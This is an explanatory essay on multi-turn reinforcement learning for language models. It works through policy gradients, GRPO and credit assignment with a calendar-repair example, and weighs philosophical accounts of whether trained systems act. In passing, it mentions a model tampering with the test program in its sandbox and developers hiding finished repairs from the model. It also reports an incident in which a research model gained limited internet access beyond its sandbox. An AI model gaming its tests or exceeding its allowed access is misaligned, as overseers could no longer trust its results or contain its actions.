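# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models, and whether it makes them act

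## Language models, reinforcement learning and the question of action

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program, searching with tools or working through a website. The model produces an output, something outside the model responds, and that response becomes part of the model's next input. Training then adjusts the model based on a score for the whole attempt, whereas an older and simpler kind of reinforcement learning scores single answers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the multi-turn method as one of the important recent methods for long tasks.

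People describe the resulting systems as searching, editing, booking and deleting. Philosophers of action have long tried to say what separates doing something from having something happen, and their answers can help us ask whether these descriptions are literally true. Showing that a system acts would not settle whether it is conscious or has moral standing.

### Predicting and sampling

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2026), the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To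 be or not to". During pretraining, developers run the network over text and code, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gives a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next.

To turn the model's probabilities into text, ordinary software uses sampling: it draws one token in accordance with the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Sampling does not always pick the most likely token. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "brown" 0.3, "red" will usually come up and "brown" fairly often. The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different answers. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation because it compares different attempts. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

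A language model's weights and sampling method together define a rule that gives a probability to each possible output, given the context so far. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy.

The fact that a language model predicts tokens does not show that predicting tokens is all it does, so it does not settle whether the model acts. Millière and Buckner call the contrary inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. First, developers go on to train the model for purposes other than prediction. Second, the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. Selection for reproductive success shaped the human hand, for example, but does not fully describe what hands do. Rejecting the fallacy is not evidence that a model does more than predict. To find out whether it does, someone has to examine the later training and the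 trained model.

### Learning from a score

Pretraining and the fine-tuning on sample conversations that usually follows both use data that contains a correct output for every input. The training procedure compares the model's prediction with the correct output and adjusts the weights to make that output more likely. This is learning from labelled examples, if the next word of a text counts as its label.

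Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it a correct output to copy. The model produces an output, and a person or program scores it with a number called the reward. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab, a psychology laboratory at New York University, compare the reward to a grade in a class. A grade shows how well a student did, but nobody could work out the answer to an exam question from the grade alone. The model therefore has to try varied outputs, and training makes the ones that score better more likely. One advantage is that trainers don't need to be able to do the task themselves. For example, a person who can't do a backflip can still score a simulated robot's attempt at one.

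### One answer, one rating

Suppose the prompt is "The leaves on my basil plant are turning yellow. What should I do?" The software samples two answers. One explains that too much water is a common cause and describes how to check the soil. The other recommends fertiliser straight away. A rater prefers the first. Developers usually collect many such human comparisons, train a second network to predict them, and use that network's scores rather than have a person rate every answer. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result directly.

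Say the scores come out at 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the first answer did 0.3 better than expected and the second 0.3 worse. That difference is the advantage. The update then moves the weights a little way in the direction that makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. With x for the prompt, y for an answer, A for its advantage, θ for the weights and π for the policy, each answer contributes

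change in θ ∝ A(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

where the last part is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the (logarithm of the) probability of y. A negative advantage reverses the direction. Methods in actual use add refinements, such as a limit on how far one update may shift the policy, but this is the core. The simplest versions apply the same advantage to every token of an answer, including the ones that had nothing to do with its quality, since the score belongs to the answer as a whole.

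In single-response training, the episode ends when the model answers, even if the prompt contains a long earlier conversation. No one acts on the answer or reports back on the result within the episode. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the aim of the standard version of this method as producing one good response to a given prompt.

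### A task in several turns

The same sort of model can also be connected to a code sandbox, a sealed-off computer where programs can run without doing damage, and given a calendar program that shows the wrong dates. The model's first output is a command to run the program's tests. The sandbox runs them and returns an error message naming a file. The second output is a command to open that file, the third changes a line in it, and the fourth runs the tests again. The old error is gone, but the model's edit has caused a new one, which the fifth output has to deal with. After perhaps a dozen rounds, the attempt ends with a final set of tests, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

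The sandbox here is the environment, each complete output is a turn, and each message that comes back is an observation. The whole attempt is an episode, and the record of its turns and observations is a trajectory. Multi-turn training is reinforcement learning over such episodes. *SAPO* (2026) describes this setup for tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Each response contains reasoning and a command, only the command goes to the environment, and the reward often arrives only when the episode ends. Delayed rewards are awkward for methods designed around single answers. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), those methods assume that a reward directly follows each output.

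*Turn-PPO* (2025) formally treats single-response training as multi-turn training with one turn. It is less clear whether moving from one turn to many matters for acting. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* found that trained models had a substantial advantage over the original ones when the budget for interaction was large. The trained models had improved mainly at recovering from errors, and their individual steps were not uniformly better. Philosophers associate that kind of correction with control over what one is doing, though a better record of recovery does not by itself show what produces it.

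### The word "agent"

Papers on multi-turn training routinely call the trained model an "agent", which by definition is something that acts, but this usage is a convention and does not show that the model acts. Hong Yu Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, shows how little supports this convention. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, and assumes without argument that artificial systems are such agents. In the textbook's sense, an agent needs only a function from sequences of inputs to outputs, which even a thermostat has.

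Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, has argued for replacing the word "agent" with "policy". Researchers were using "agent" by 1995, long before they trained today's large networks, and they did not choose it after studying which training methods produce planning or the pursuit of goals. Yet the word makes it seem obvious that reinforcement learning produces these things and that training on prediction does not. Turner asks why one way of adjusting weights should build planning machinery when another does not. He suspects that people's answers depend mostly on the vocabulary, and compares using the word to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal".

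"Policy" describes what the trained system computes without specifying how. Turner allows that some policies may deserve the stronger word. It would fit a policy found to search ahead for ways to reach an internally represented goal. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning combines abilities from pretraining into the pursuit of goals, but regards this as an empirical claim that needs evidence. In the update above, reward is a number in a formula, and the model need never receive it as input. The word "reward" invites a similar mistake because it suggests pleasure, and hence something the policy seeks.

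One reply to Turner's proposal was that changing a whole field's terminology would take too much effort, and that it is better to keep "agent" and correct the false associations as they come up. Another accepted the neutral word "policy" but held that the two kinds of training differ in a relevant way. On this view, prediction constrains a model at every token, while a sparse, distant reward constrains it far less and can be earned only through outputs that lead to the reward later, so goal-like structure is more likely to form. This is the kind of argument Turner was asking for, because it concerns the training itself and its soundness doesn't depend on what the result is called. Strictly speaking, though, a policy is a function, and a function does not act. If anything here acts, it is a running system that repeatedly samples from the policy, with its outputs connected to something they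 can affect.

### Raising an arm

The usual starting point for deciding what counts as an action is a question from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When I raise my arm, my arm goes up. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. On the common reading, some arm-risings are actions and others are not, such as when a sleeping person's arm jerks because someone tickles them, and the task is to find the extra factor that the actions have. Early modern philosophers such as Descartes and Hobbes thought it was a desire or an act of will behind the movement. Many philosophers now say it is an intention.

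This reading is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports that some critics deny that an action is a bodily movement plus some further ingredient, and expect every attempt to build an action out of simpler parts to fail. Wittgenstein's remarks also give little support to the search for such an ingredient. He wrote that a person's wish is not an instrument for bringing about a movement. A person can wait for their heart to stop thudding, but they do not have to wait for their arm to go up, because they can raise it. He also took it as a mark of voluntary movement that it does not surprise the person who makes it. On the critics' view, features such as control or a lack of surprise help us recognise acting and can count as evidence of it, but they are not components that add up to it.

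The same question arises for the system in the sandbox. If it outputs a command to delete a file and the file disappears, is there anything more to the claim that the system deleted the file? Wong points out a difference from the human case. Nobody doubts that people can act, so philosophers have gone straight to asking which parts of human behaviour are actions. Whether an artificial system can act at all is a prior question that is still open.

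Watching a system is not enough to tell whether it is an agent, because people readily see agency even in simple geometric shapes moving on a screen, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. Internal structure is also unreliable on its own, because philosophers have based their requirements for agency on humans and animals, and may be mistaking one way of being an agent for the only way. Wong concludes that we have to consider both behaviour and internal structure. The details of a language model's training are therefore relevant, since they help to show what its behaviour depends on.

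### Activity, minimal agency and intentional action

"Acting" also has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest, mere activity, anything that causes a change acts, as a fire does when it burns a log. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a stronger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a long tradition in setting apart what people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater, as a practical use of reason.

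The middle level is the hardest to describe. Elisabeth Pacherie (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, argues that the study of mind needs a less demanding notion than full intentional action, one that covers grazing zebras, infants reaching for toys and much of what human adults do out of habit. In *Agency* (2026), Pacherie adds that philosophers who begin with intentional action struggle to say anything positive about simpler kinds. The term "minimal agency" refers to the least a system needs to count as doing something, and accounts of that minimum vary. Tyler Burge requires coordinated behaviour that comes from the whole organism's central capacities, and thinks some single-celled creatures qualify. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues require a unified system, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its interactions with them according to its own goal or norm.

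It is also unclear where the middle level stops. The encyclopedia lists a cat stalking a bird as an example of acting short of the human kind, but Wittgenstein used the same example to illustrate the natural expression of an intention.

Some philosophers would drop the middle level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, on which an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. If a woman turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is also her action, because she flipped the switch intentionally. Taken as an account of all agency, this conception excludes bacteria, probably ants, and any language model that lacks intentions, however well it repairs calendars. A more modest reading, which the encyclopedia also sets out, takes the theory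 to describe one central kind of agency and leaves room for others, which makes it easier to account for what ants do.

Evidence for one level is often not evidence for the next. A model whose command wipes a disk has shown activity, but so has a power surge that does the same. Adjusting behaviour to feedback may be some evidence of minimal agency, but a bacterium swimming towards sugar does this too, and nobody supposes that it has reasons or a plan. Higher levels may not even require the lower ones. Barandiaran and colleagues tie minimal agency to metabolism, the chemical upkeep of a living body, and conclude that existing artificial systems do not have it. A system could lack minimal agency in this sense and still, in principle, reason its way to a goal. Wong likewise sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have mental agency, the kind people exercise in working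 through a problem, without first having bodily agency.

### Five conditions on acting

The conditions that philosophers have placed on acting come from rival theories, and hardly anyone would insist on all of them. Five bear directly on systems that come out of multi-turn training:

- **Learning from consequences.** What the system does depends on what its earlier outputs led to, a requirement that Fred Dretske and Patrick Butlin develop in different ways.
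- **Guidance.** The system controls its behaviour while the behaviour is under way, and would correct it if it went off course.
- **Knowledge of what one is doing.** The system can tell its own doings from events that merely occur, and does not learn of them only as an onlooker would.
- **Reasons and plans.** The system does things because of what it aims at and how it takes them to help, and it can hold to a plan over time, as Davidson and Michael Bratman respectively emphasise.
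- **Being a distinct system with goals of its own.** There is a definite thing that does the acting, and the goals belong to it rather than only to its makers or users.

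## How a model's output changes what it sees next

Suppose the calendar program from the earlier example has one bug. A line in dates.py treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. This is wrong for 2100, because years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A test that expects 28 days in February 2100 therefore fails, and a model in training has to fix the program.

### One episode, step by step

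Before the model produces anything, ordinary software called the harness starts a fresh copy of the faulty program in a sandbox and puts together the prompt, which describes the fault and lists the commands the model may use. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of software repair, the model can run command-line programs, display part of a file, replace one piece of text in a file with another, or finish.

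The model's first turn is only text, consisting of some reasoning and a command to run the tests. The harness finds the command in the text and passes it to the sandbox, which runs it. The test program prints a few lines showing that the February 2100 test expected 28 but got 29, and that it used a function in dates.py. The harness adds these lines to the end of the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

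In its second turn, the model opens dates.py, and the file's contents are added to its context. In the third, it replaces the faulty line with one that rules out every year ending in 00 as a leap year. The sandbox returns only a short confirmation, but the file on its disk has changed. In the fourth turn, the model runs the tests again. February 2100 now passes, but February 2000, which passed before, fails because 2000 is divisible by 400 and was a leap year. The model would not have seen this failure if it had not made that edit. It adds the missing exception in the fifth turn. In the sixth the tests pass, and in the seventh it issues the finish command.

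An episode can also end because the model runs out of turns or time. Huang and colleagues allow 20 turns per episode in training and 50 in testing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run of more than 100 million episodes. The median episode took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took over an hour. The developers kept updating the weights while episodes were under way, so later turns of a long episode could come from slightly different weights than earlier ones.

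*One to More, More to One* (2026) lists the parts of a typical repair task: a repository (the project's files), the version that contains the fault, a description of the problem, an environment where the code runs, and a verifier (a program that runs the tests). Some tests have to go from failing to passing, like the one for 2100. Others have to keep passing, like the one for 2000. The model earns the reward at the end only if both kinds pass. Reflection AI takes the model's changes to the code and tests them in a separate environment. A model that tampered with the test program in its own sandbox could therefore change what it sees later, but the tampering could not directly affect the scoring.

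### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such an episode as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the current output, and "partially observable" means that the model does not see the whole state. Notation varies a little between papers, but the parts are these:

- s_t is the state of the environment at step t, drawn from the set S of possible states. In the example it is everything in the sandbox, including files the model has never opened.
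- a_t is the model's output at step t, from the set A of possible outputs. The formalism calls it an action, by the same convention that makes the model an "agent".
- P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state.
- o_t is the observation at step t, from the set Ω of possible observations, and O is the rule that produces it from the state.
- R(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t. In the example it stays at 0 until the end.
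- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81.
- T is the horizon, the number of steps in the episode.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* uses TextWorld, a text adventure game, as an example. After the model outputs "go south", it receives the observation that the player is in front of a garden, while the state contains the complete game world. In a repository, the observation depends on both the command and the files. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with P(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), a single distribution over the next state and the next observation.

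Since the model cannot see s_t, it works from the history h_t, which contains the prompt and all the turns and observations so far. The probability of a whole episode, hidden states included, is then

p(s_0) · ∏_t π_θ(a_t | h_t) · P(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where p(s_0) is the probability of the starting state and ∏ multiplies the terms for every step. The weights θ appear only in π, the policy. Training does not alter how the sandbox responds to a command. It alters which commands the model is likely to issue, and through them which responses come back. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward,

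J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework to compare the two kinds of training. Single-response training is the special case with T = 1, where the sum has one term.

| | Single-response training | Multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, which the model sees in full | The environment, which the model sees in part |
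| Possible outputs | Text | Text, and commands that query or change the environment |
| What follows an output | The episode ends | The state may change, and an observation comes back |
| Reward | One score for the answer | Possible at any step, often only at the end |
| Horizon | T = 1 | T > 1 |
| Objective | E[r(a)] | E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)] |

When the horizon is one step, a model's output can still have effects, but the model doesn't see them during the episode. Suppose the prompt contains dates.py and the failing test, and the model writes its repair in a single answer. A verifier applies the repair, runs the tests and returns a score. If the repair ruled out every year ending in 00 as a leap year, the failure for 2000 would lower the score, and the model would have no chance to respond. With a longer horizon, the effects of an output can become part of the model's later inputs.

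Zhang and colleagues go further and say that multi-turn training turns passive sequence generators into autonomous, decision-making agents. The formalism alone does not support that, since it also fits a thermostat. Deciding whether such a loop is enough for agency requires a separate argument.

Plain text can also change what the model sees next, though they treat it as leaving the environment unchanged and reserve queries and changes for specially marked commands. For example, 59% of Reflection AI's tasks for general tool use included a simulated user that the model could ask follow-up questions. If the user answers, the model sees the answer next, just as it would see the result of a command.

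### What an output changes

The same formalism covers environments in which outputs have very different effects. In a search task, an output changes what the model sees and almost nothing else. Reflection AI trained its model, Beam, with two search tools. One takes a query and returns web addresses, page titles and snippets of about 200 characters. The other takes an address and returns the text of the page, up to 8,000 tokens, or just the passages that match a pattern. To answer a question about the birthplace of a building's architect, the model might first find the architect's name and then use it in a second query. The first result lets the model write the second query, but neither search changes the pages themselves.

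Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 over a long stretch of training that contained no search tasks. Practice on other tasks where the model's output changes what it sees next, such as software repair, could explain the improvement. But the training also included mathematics, science and competitive programming, so the cause could instead be better reasoning in general.

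In a code repository, a model's output can change files that later steps depend on. Reflection AI's repair tasks start from changes that programmers made to existing projects. Reflection AI restores the project to its earlier version, then checks that the verifier fails on that version and passes once the original change is reapplied. It also removes the project's later history from the sandbox, because the model might otherwise find the finished repair there.

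A model's output may affect a repository without the effect being visible immediately. In an example from Long and colleagues, deleting report.txt produces no informative message, but a later attempt to read the file returns an error. An output can therefore affect later observations through both the text in the context and the contents of the disk.

*A Practitioner's Guide* provides some evidence that going round this loop is useful. It tested an 8-billion-parameter model on real programming tasks. With a limit of 10 tool calls, the model succeeded about 3% of the time with or without multi-turn training. With 25 calls the trained model reached 18%, and with 40 it reached 22%, while the untrained model stayed at 4%. However, the experimenters also doubled the context from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens as they raised the call limit from 10 to 40, so the larger context might explain part of the gain.

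Web tasks can have effects that nobody can undo. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes multi-turn training on live websites, with each attempt in its own isolated browser. This keeps crashes, old cookies and other side effects of one attempt from affecting the others, but it cannot recall a message or cancel an order that has already reached the site's server. Live sites also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Pages load at different speeds, pop-ups appear and connections fail, so what the model sees next may depend little on its last output.

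One way to avoid both problems is to train on copies of websites. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding model builds a working copy of a real site, along with scripts that reset it after use. The copy keeps enough of the site's functions for the model being trained to carry out tasks and for software to check the results, though it is not identical to the original. In *WebGym* (2026), a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning on web tasks raised a model's success rate on test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%.

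### The loop in ordinary text generation

Every language model already feeds its own outputs back to itself, one token at a time. If a closed loop is an arrangement in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, a model writing a single answer about a basil plant is already in one, and multi-turn training seems to add nothing new in kind. The notation can make this look even more plausible. Huang and colleagues define the state as the whole context so far, and the next state as

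s_{t+1} = s_t ∘ a_t ∘ o_t

where ∘ joins pieces of text end to end. Adding a token to an answer is the same operation.

*Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of a single answer, where a_t is one token and the next state is, with probability 1, the text so far plus that token. But when the model issues a command to run the tests, its next input also includes the results, o_t, which depend on a file it has not yet read.

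In information theory, an observation to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If the model gave the exact result a probability of 1/8, seeing that result provides 3 bits. Appending a token that the software has already sampled adds no information.

Tokens are sampled at random, so the model's next input is also undetermined before each draw. But the draw depends only on the model's own probabilities and a random number generator, so the token carries no new information about the calendar program.

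This distinction depends on whether the model's context and output already determine what comes back. Zhang and colleagues present it as a contrast between certain and uncertain transitions, but a sandbox can be entirely deterministic, and *A Practitioner's Guide* assumes that its environments are. Even though the same tests on the same files give the same result every time, that result is new to a model that has not seen it.

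The objection is partly right, because tokens that bring no outside information can still be useful. If the model works out in writing that 2100 is not divisible by 400, it can use that result in later steps, much as a person uses the intermediate lines of a long division, even though the result already followed from the numbers. Some observations also bring hardly any information, such as the confirmation after an edit that was almost certain to succeed. A multi-turn episode therefore differs from ordinary text generation only at the points where something outside the context helps determine what the model sees next.

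### Where the loop weakens

A model trained on a recorded episode has no influence over it, even though the recording can look exactly like a live episode. Suppose a log of another system's repair shows the contents of dates.py after the second turn. If the model being trained on that log asks for a different file then, dates.py appears anyway. The loop is open for this model because the observations, though real, follow from the other system's outputs.

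Capture-and-replay systems for websites are less rigid because they can respond to a model's choices with saved pages. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebAnything* that the possible interactions then depend on what the system captured and how well it can replay it. They instead rebuild sites automatically in a form that models can use and reset, and have produced 244 of them.

Recordings do less harm in search tasks because searching would not have changed the pages anyway. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now interact with a stored version of the web during training. As long as a model's queries determine which stored pages it receives, its output still affects what it sees next.

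Another language model can also simulate the environment by reading each command and writing what a real program might have returned. In the simulated workplaces of *OccuBench* (2026), the simulating model maintains the current state only implicitly, through its context window. If a calendar repair were run this way, dates.py would exist only as text, which the simulating model would have to keep consistent.

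Long and colleagues had a model attempt household tasks in ALFWorld, once in the actual game program and once with another language model simulating it. They then replayed the commands from the simulated attempts in the actual program. With a simply prompted simulator, the model succeeded on 97% of tasks in the simulation, but only 3% of the replayed attempts worked. When the model worked in the actual program directly, it succeeded on 93% of tasks. In one simulated attempt, the model used a "put" command that the game does not support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and the rest of the attempt continued as if it were.

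A better simulator, which used notes from recorded episodes and kept an explicit record of the current state, raised the replay figure to 85%. In SciWorld, a game set in a science laboratory, the figure rose less, from 45% to 60%. Replay is a harsh test because a fixed list of commands cannot adapt to an unexpected result, but both simulators were given the same test.

*Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) argues that a simulator does not have to be accurate. A model learning to use a weather service needs to pick the right tool, give it the right city and date, and read the reply correctly, so it matters little whether the reported rain in Seattle is real. The paper also cites ZeroSearch, a project in which models trained with simulated search did about as well as models trained with real search, and sometimes better.

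These results are consistent with the failures in ALFWorld. A weather query or a search does not change the environment, so a simulator that gives a plausible reply each time may be enough for practice. Moving an object or editing a file does change the environment, and a simulator that loses track of the change will return observations that no real environment would. But Long and colleagues did not train models in their simulators, so their figures do not measure how much a poor simulator would damage learning.

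Even with an unreliable simulator, the trained model's outputs affect its observations, and it cannot fully predict what will come back. But those observations depend on another model's predictions about files and objects, not on the files and objects themselves. *EnvACE* (2026) trains a model to rehearse the environment's responses itself, as part of its own trajectories. If an episode consisted only of such rehearsal, the model would observe only its own text, as in ordinary text generation.

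The loop can also weaken on the model's side, because the harness does not have to show the model everything that has happened. Cheng and colleagues write the next observation as o_{t+1} = C(z_0, …, z_t), where each z is the complete record of one step and C is a rule for building the context. The rule may keep earlier steps, summarise them or leave them out. If it leaves out the third turn of the calendar repair, the model can still find the edit by reopening dates.py, though the file may not show who made it. An early search changed only the context, so leaving it out removes its only effect.

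### Whether a sandbox counts as a world

A sandbox can seem too artificial for what happens in it to count as a real effect. Unlike with the outside world, developers can save its state, restore it and run it forward again with a different model output. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this to compare what would have followed from alternative commands. In *SPROUT* (2026), a reviewing model examines failed attempts at a coding task, picks an earlier step and writes a new next turn. The software then restores the disk to its condition just after that step, runs the new commands and records the real results.

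When the model edits dates.py in a sandbox, the data on a physical storage device changes, and the calendar program then computes different dates. Restoring an old copy later doesn't cancel the edit, just as setting up a chessboard again doesn't cancel the previous game. The file also has contents whether or not they appear in any model's context, so it can produce a result the model did not expect. For the purposes of the loop, a sandbox is therefore a small world, more so than a repository that exists only in another model's text.

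Resetting the environment removes lasting consequences. A command that wipes the repository can lose the model the reward for one episode, but the next episode starts from a clean copy. The same command on a company's only copy of its code would be a disaster, and the reward doesn't reflect that difference unless the developers build it in. The sandbox can also fail to keep the model separate from the outside world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) disclosed that a research model had gained limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

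## How a final reward changes earlier steps

In the calendar repair, the model opened dates.py in its second turn, but the only reward came after the seventh. Training has to use that one number, which scores the whole episode, to change how likely the model is to open the file next time. The policy gradient is the formula that makes this possible. Training methods differ mainly in how they divide the final reward among the turns.

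### The policy gradient

Write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its total reward and p_θ(τ) for its probability when the weights are θ. The expected reward is the sum over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) · R(τ)

Training should move the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇_θ J. Changing the weights changes how probable a trajectory is, but not the reward it earns, so

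∇_θ J = Σ_τ R(τ) · ∇_θ p_θ(τ)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. Trainers can only run the model and collect some attempts. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round the problem. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log p = ∇p / p, and therefore ∇p = p · ∇ log p. Putting this into the sum gives

∇_θ J = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) · R(τ) · ∇_θ log p_θ(τ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇_θ log p_θ(τ) ]

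This is an average over trajectories that the model itself produces, so a sample of attempts can estimate it.

The probability of an episode is the product given earlier, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log p(s_0) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | h_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Since only the policy π depends on the weights, the first and last terms have a derivative of zero and drop out, which leaves

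∇_θ J = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ]

After each attempt, training raises the probability of every turn in proportion to the reward for the whole attempt. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that when an attempt has only one turn, the method reduces to the update for single-response training.

The environment affects learning because it helps determine which trajectories occur and what reward they receive. But its probabilities don't appear in the update, so the trainers don't need to know them, and the model doesn't need to represent how a command produces its result. Similarly, a person can find out which of ten keys opens a door by trying them, without knowing how locks work. A language model may well represent a good deal about how test programs behave anyway, because its pretraining data included so much about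 them.

The formula gives correct results on average, but it is very noisy, and two changes reduce the noise without shifting the average. Both rest on the fact that the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1:

Σ_a π_θ(a | h) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | h) = Σ_a ∇_θ π_θ(a | h) = ∇_θ 1 = 0

Adding a number to the reward does not change the average training update if the number does not depend on which output the model chose. When computing the update for a turn, trainers can therefore leave out rewards that arrived before it, since the turn cannot have caused them. They can also subtract a baseline, such as the reward the model usually gets on the task.

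### Four attempts at one repair

Suppose the model tries the calendar repair four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares these scores with one another. If μ is the group's mean and σ its standard deviation, attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The mean here is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one attempt had passed, it would have received about +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all four had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would be 0 and the group would not change the weights at all.

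GRPO gives the same advantage to every turn of an attempt. Suppose that in the first attempt the model opened the project's README file, which has nothing about dates, and then corrected the leap-year rule. Both steps get +1. In the second attempt, the model opened dates.py, fixed 2100, broke 2000 and finished without running the tests again. Opening dates.py was a sensible step, but it gets −1. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in online shopping. A model that finds the right item, opens its page and picks the right colour gets zero for all of it if it never clicks the button to buy.

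GRPO also limits how far one update can go, a feature taken from the older proximal policy optimization (PPO). Training compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model produced the attempt. With a typical limit of 0.2, a token's advantage stops affecting the update once the token's probability has risen by 20%, if the advantage is positive, or fallen by 20%, if it is negative.

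### Steps that made no difference

Successful attempts can contain many wasted steps. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, compiled a graph of valid steps from successful attempts and checked other attempts against it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, 41.6% of the steps in its successful attempts at ALFWorld's household tasks matched no valid step in the graph, as did 39.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Some of these steps may have been useful but absent from earlier successes, although the graph grows as new successes come in.

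Such steps can be harmful. Ding and colleagues stopped one ALFWorld attempt partway and let the model continue 50 times from the same state. It succeeded 82% of the time. When they added four invalid steps to the history in the model's context, without changing the simulated house, success fell to 58%. This is a single test case, but it suggests that clutter in the context can lead the model to make mistakes in later turns.

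GRPO doesn't steadily train models to waste steps, but it can reinforce a useless step by chance. Suppose a model opens the README in 20 of 100 attempts, and half of the attempts succeed whether or not it does. Ten of the README steps then get +1 and ten get −1, so the updates cancel. In a group of four attempts, however, the model might open the README only once. If that attempt happens to pass, the update makes opening the README more likely.

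Pernot and Retault (*Drowning in Routine*, 2026) prove a general version of this. They call a situation routine if the chances of each final reward are the same whatever the model does next. For example, a coding model that has decided to inspect a test failure might run all the tests, run only the failing one or read a saved log. When every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage, the pushes on routine turns average zero, but individual pushes can be nonzero, so each routine turn adds noise to the update. A perfect estimate of each turn's own effect would make every push on a routine turn zero.

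Pernot and Retault compared turn-by-turn credit with one advantage per attempt in an artificial task where a small network had to choose the right doors, with routine turns added in between. When only one turn in 51 mattered, turn-by-turn credit made the update's signal-to-noise ratio 17.4 times higher. But using one advantage per attempt only about doubled the number of training steps needed to reach the same performance, and when every turn mattered, the two methods took about equally long. Pernot and Retault did not test language models on real tasks, and no one has measured how many turns in a typical software repair are routine.

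If a useless step lowers the chance of success, it appears more often in failed attempts, so on average training makes it less likely. GRPO can therefore eliminate harmful steps eventually, even though it rewards them when the attempt succeeds. Ding and colleagues sped this up by giving invalid steps in successful attempts no credit, and by penalising steps in failed attempts more heavily when a long stretch without progress followed. Their changes raised GRPO's success rate by up to 16.7 percentage points.

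### Credit for each turn

Finer credit requires a judgement about how good the situation was before and after each turn. The usual measure is the value V(h), which is the reward that the current policy can expect on average if it continues from history h. Similarly, Q(h, a) is the reward it can expect after producing output a there. The advantage of the output is the difference:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

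Suppose the attempt in which the model opened the README had only three turns. The model opened the README in the first turn, found and corrected the leap-year rule with a single command in the second, and ended the attempt in the third. The estimated value was 0.5 before the first turn, 0.4 before the second and 0.9 before the third, and the final reward was 1.

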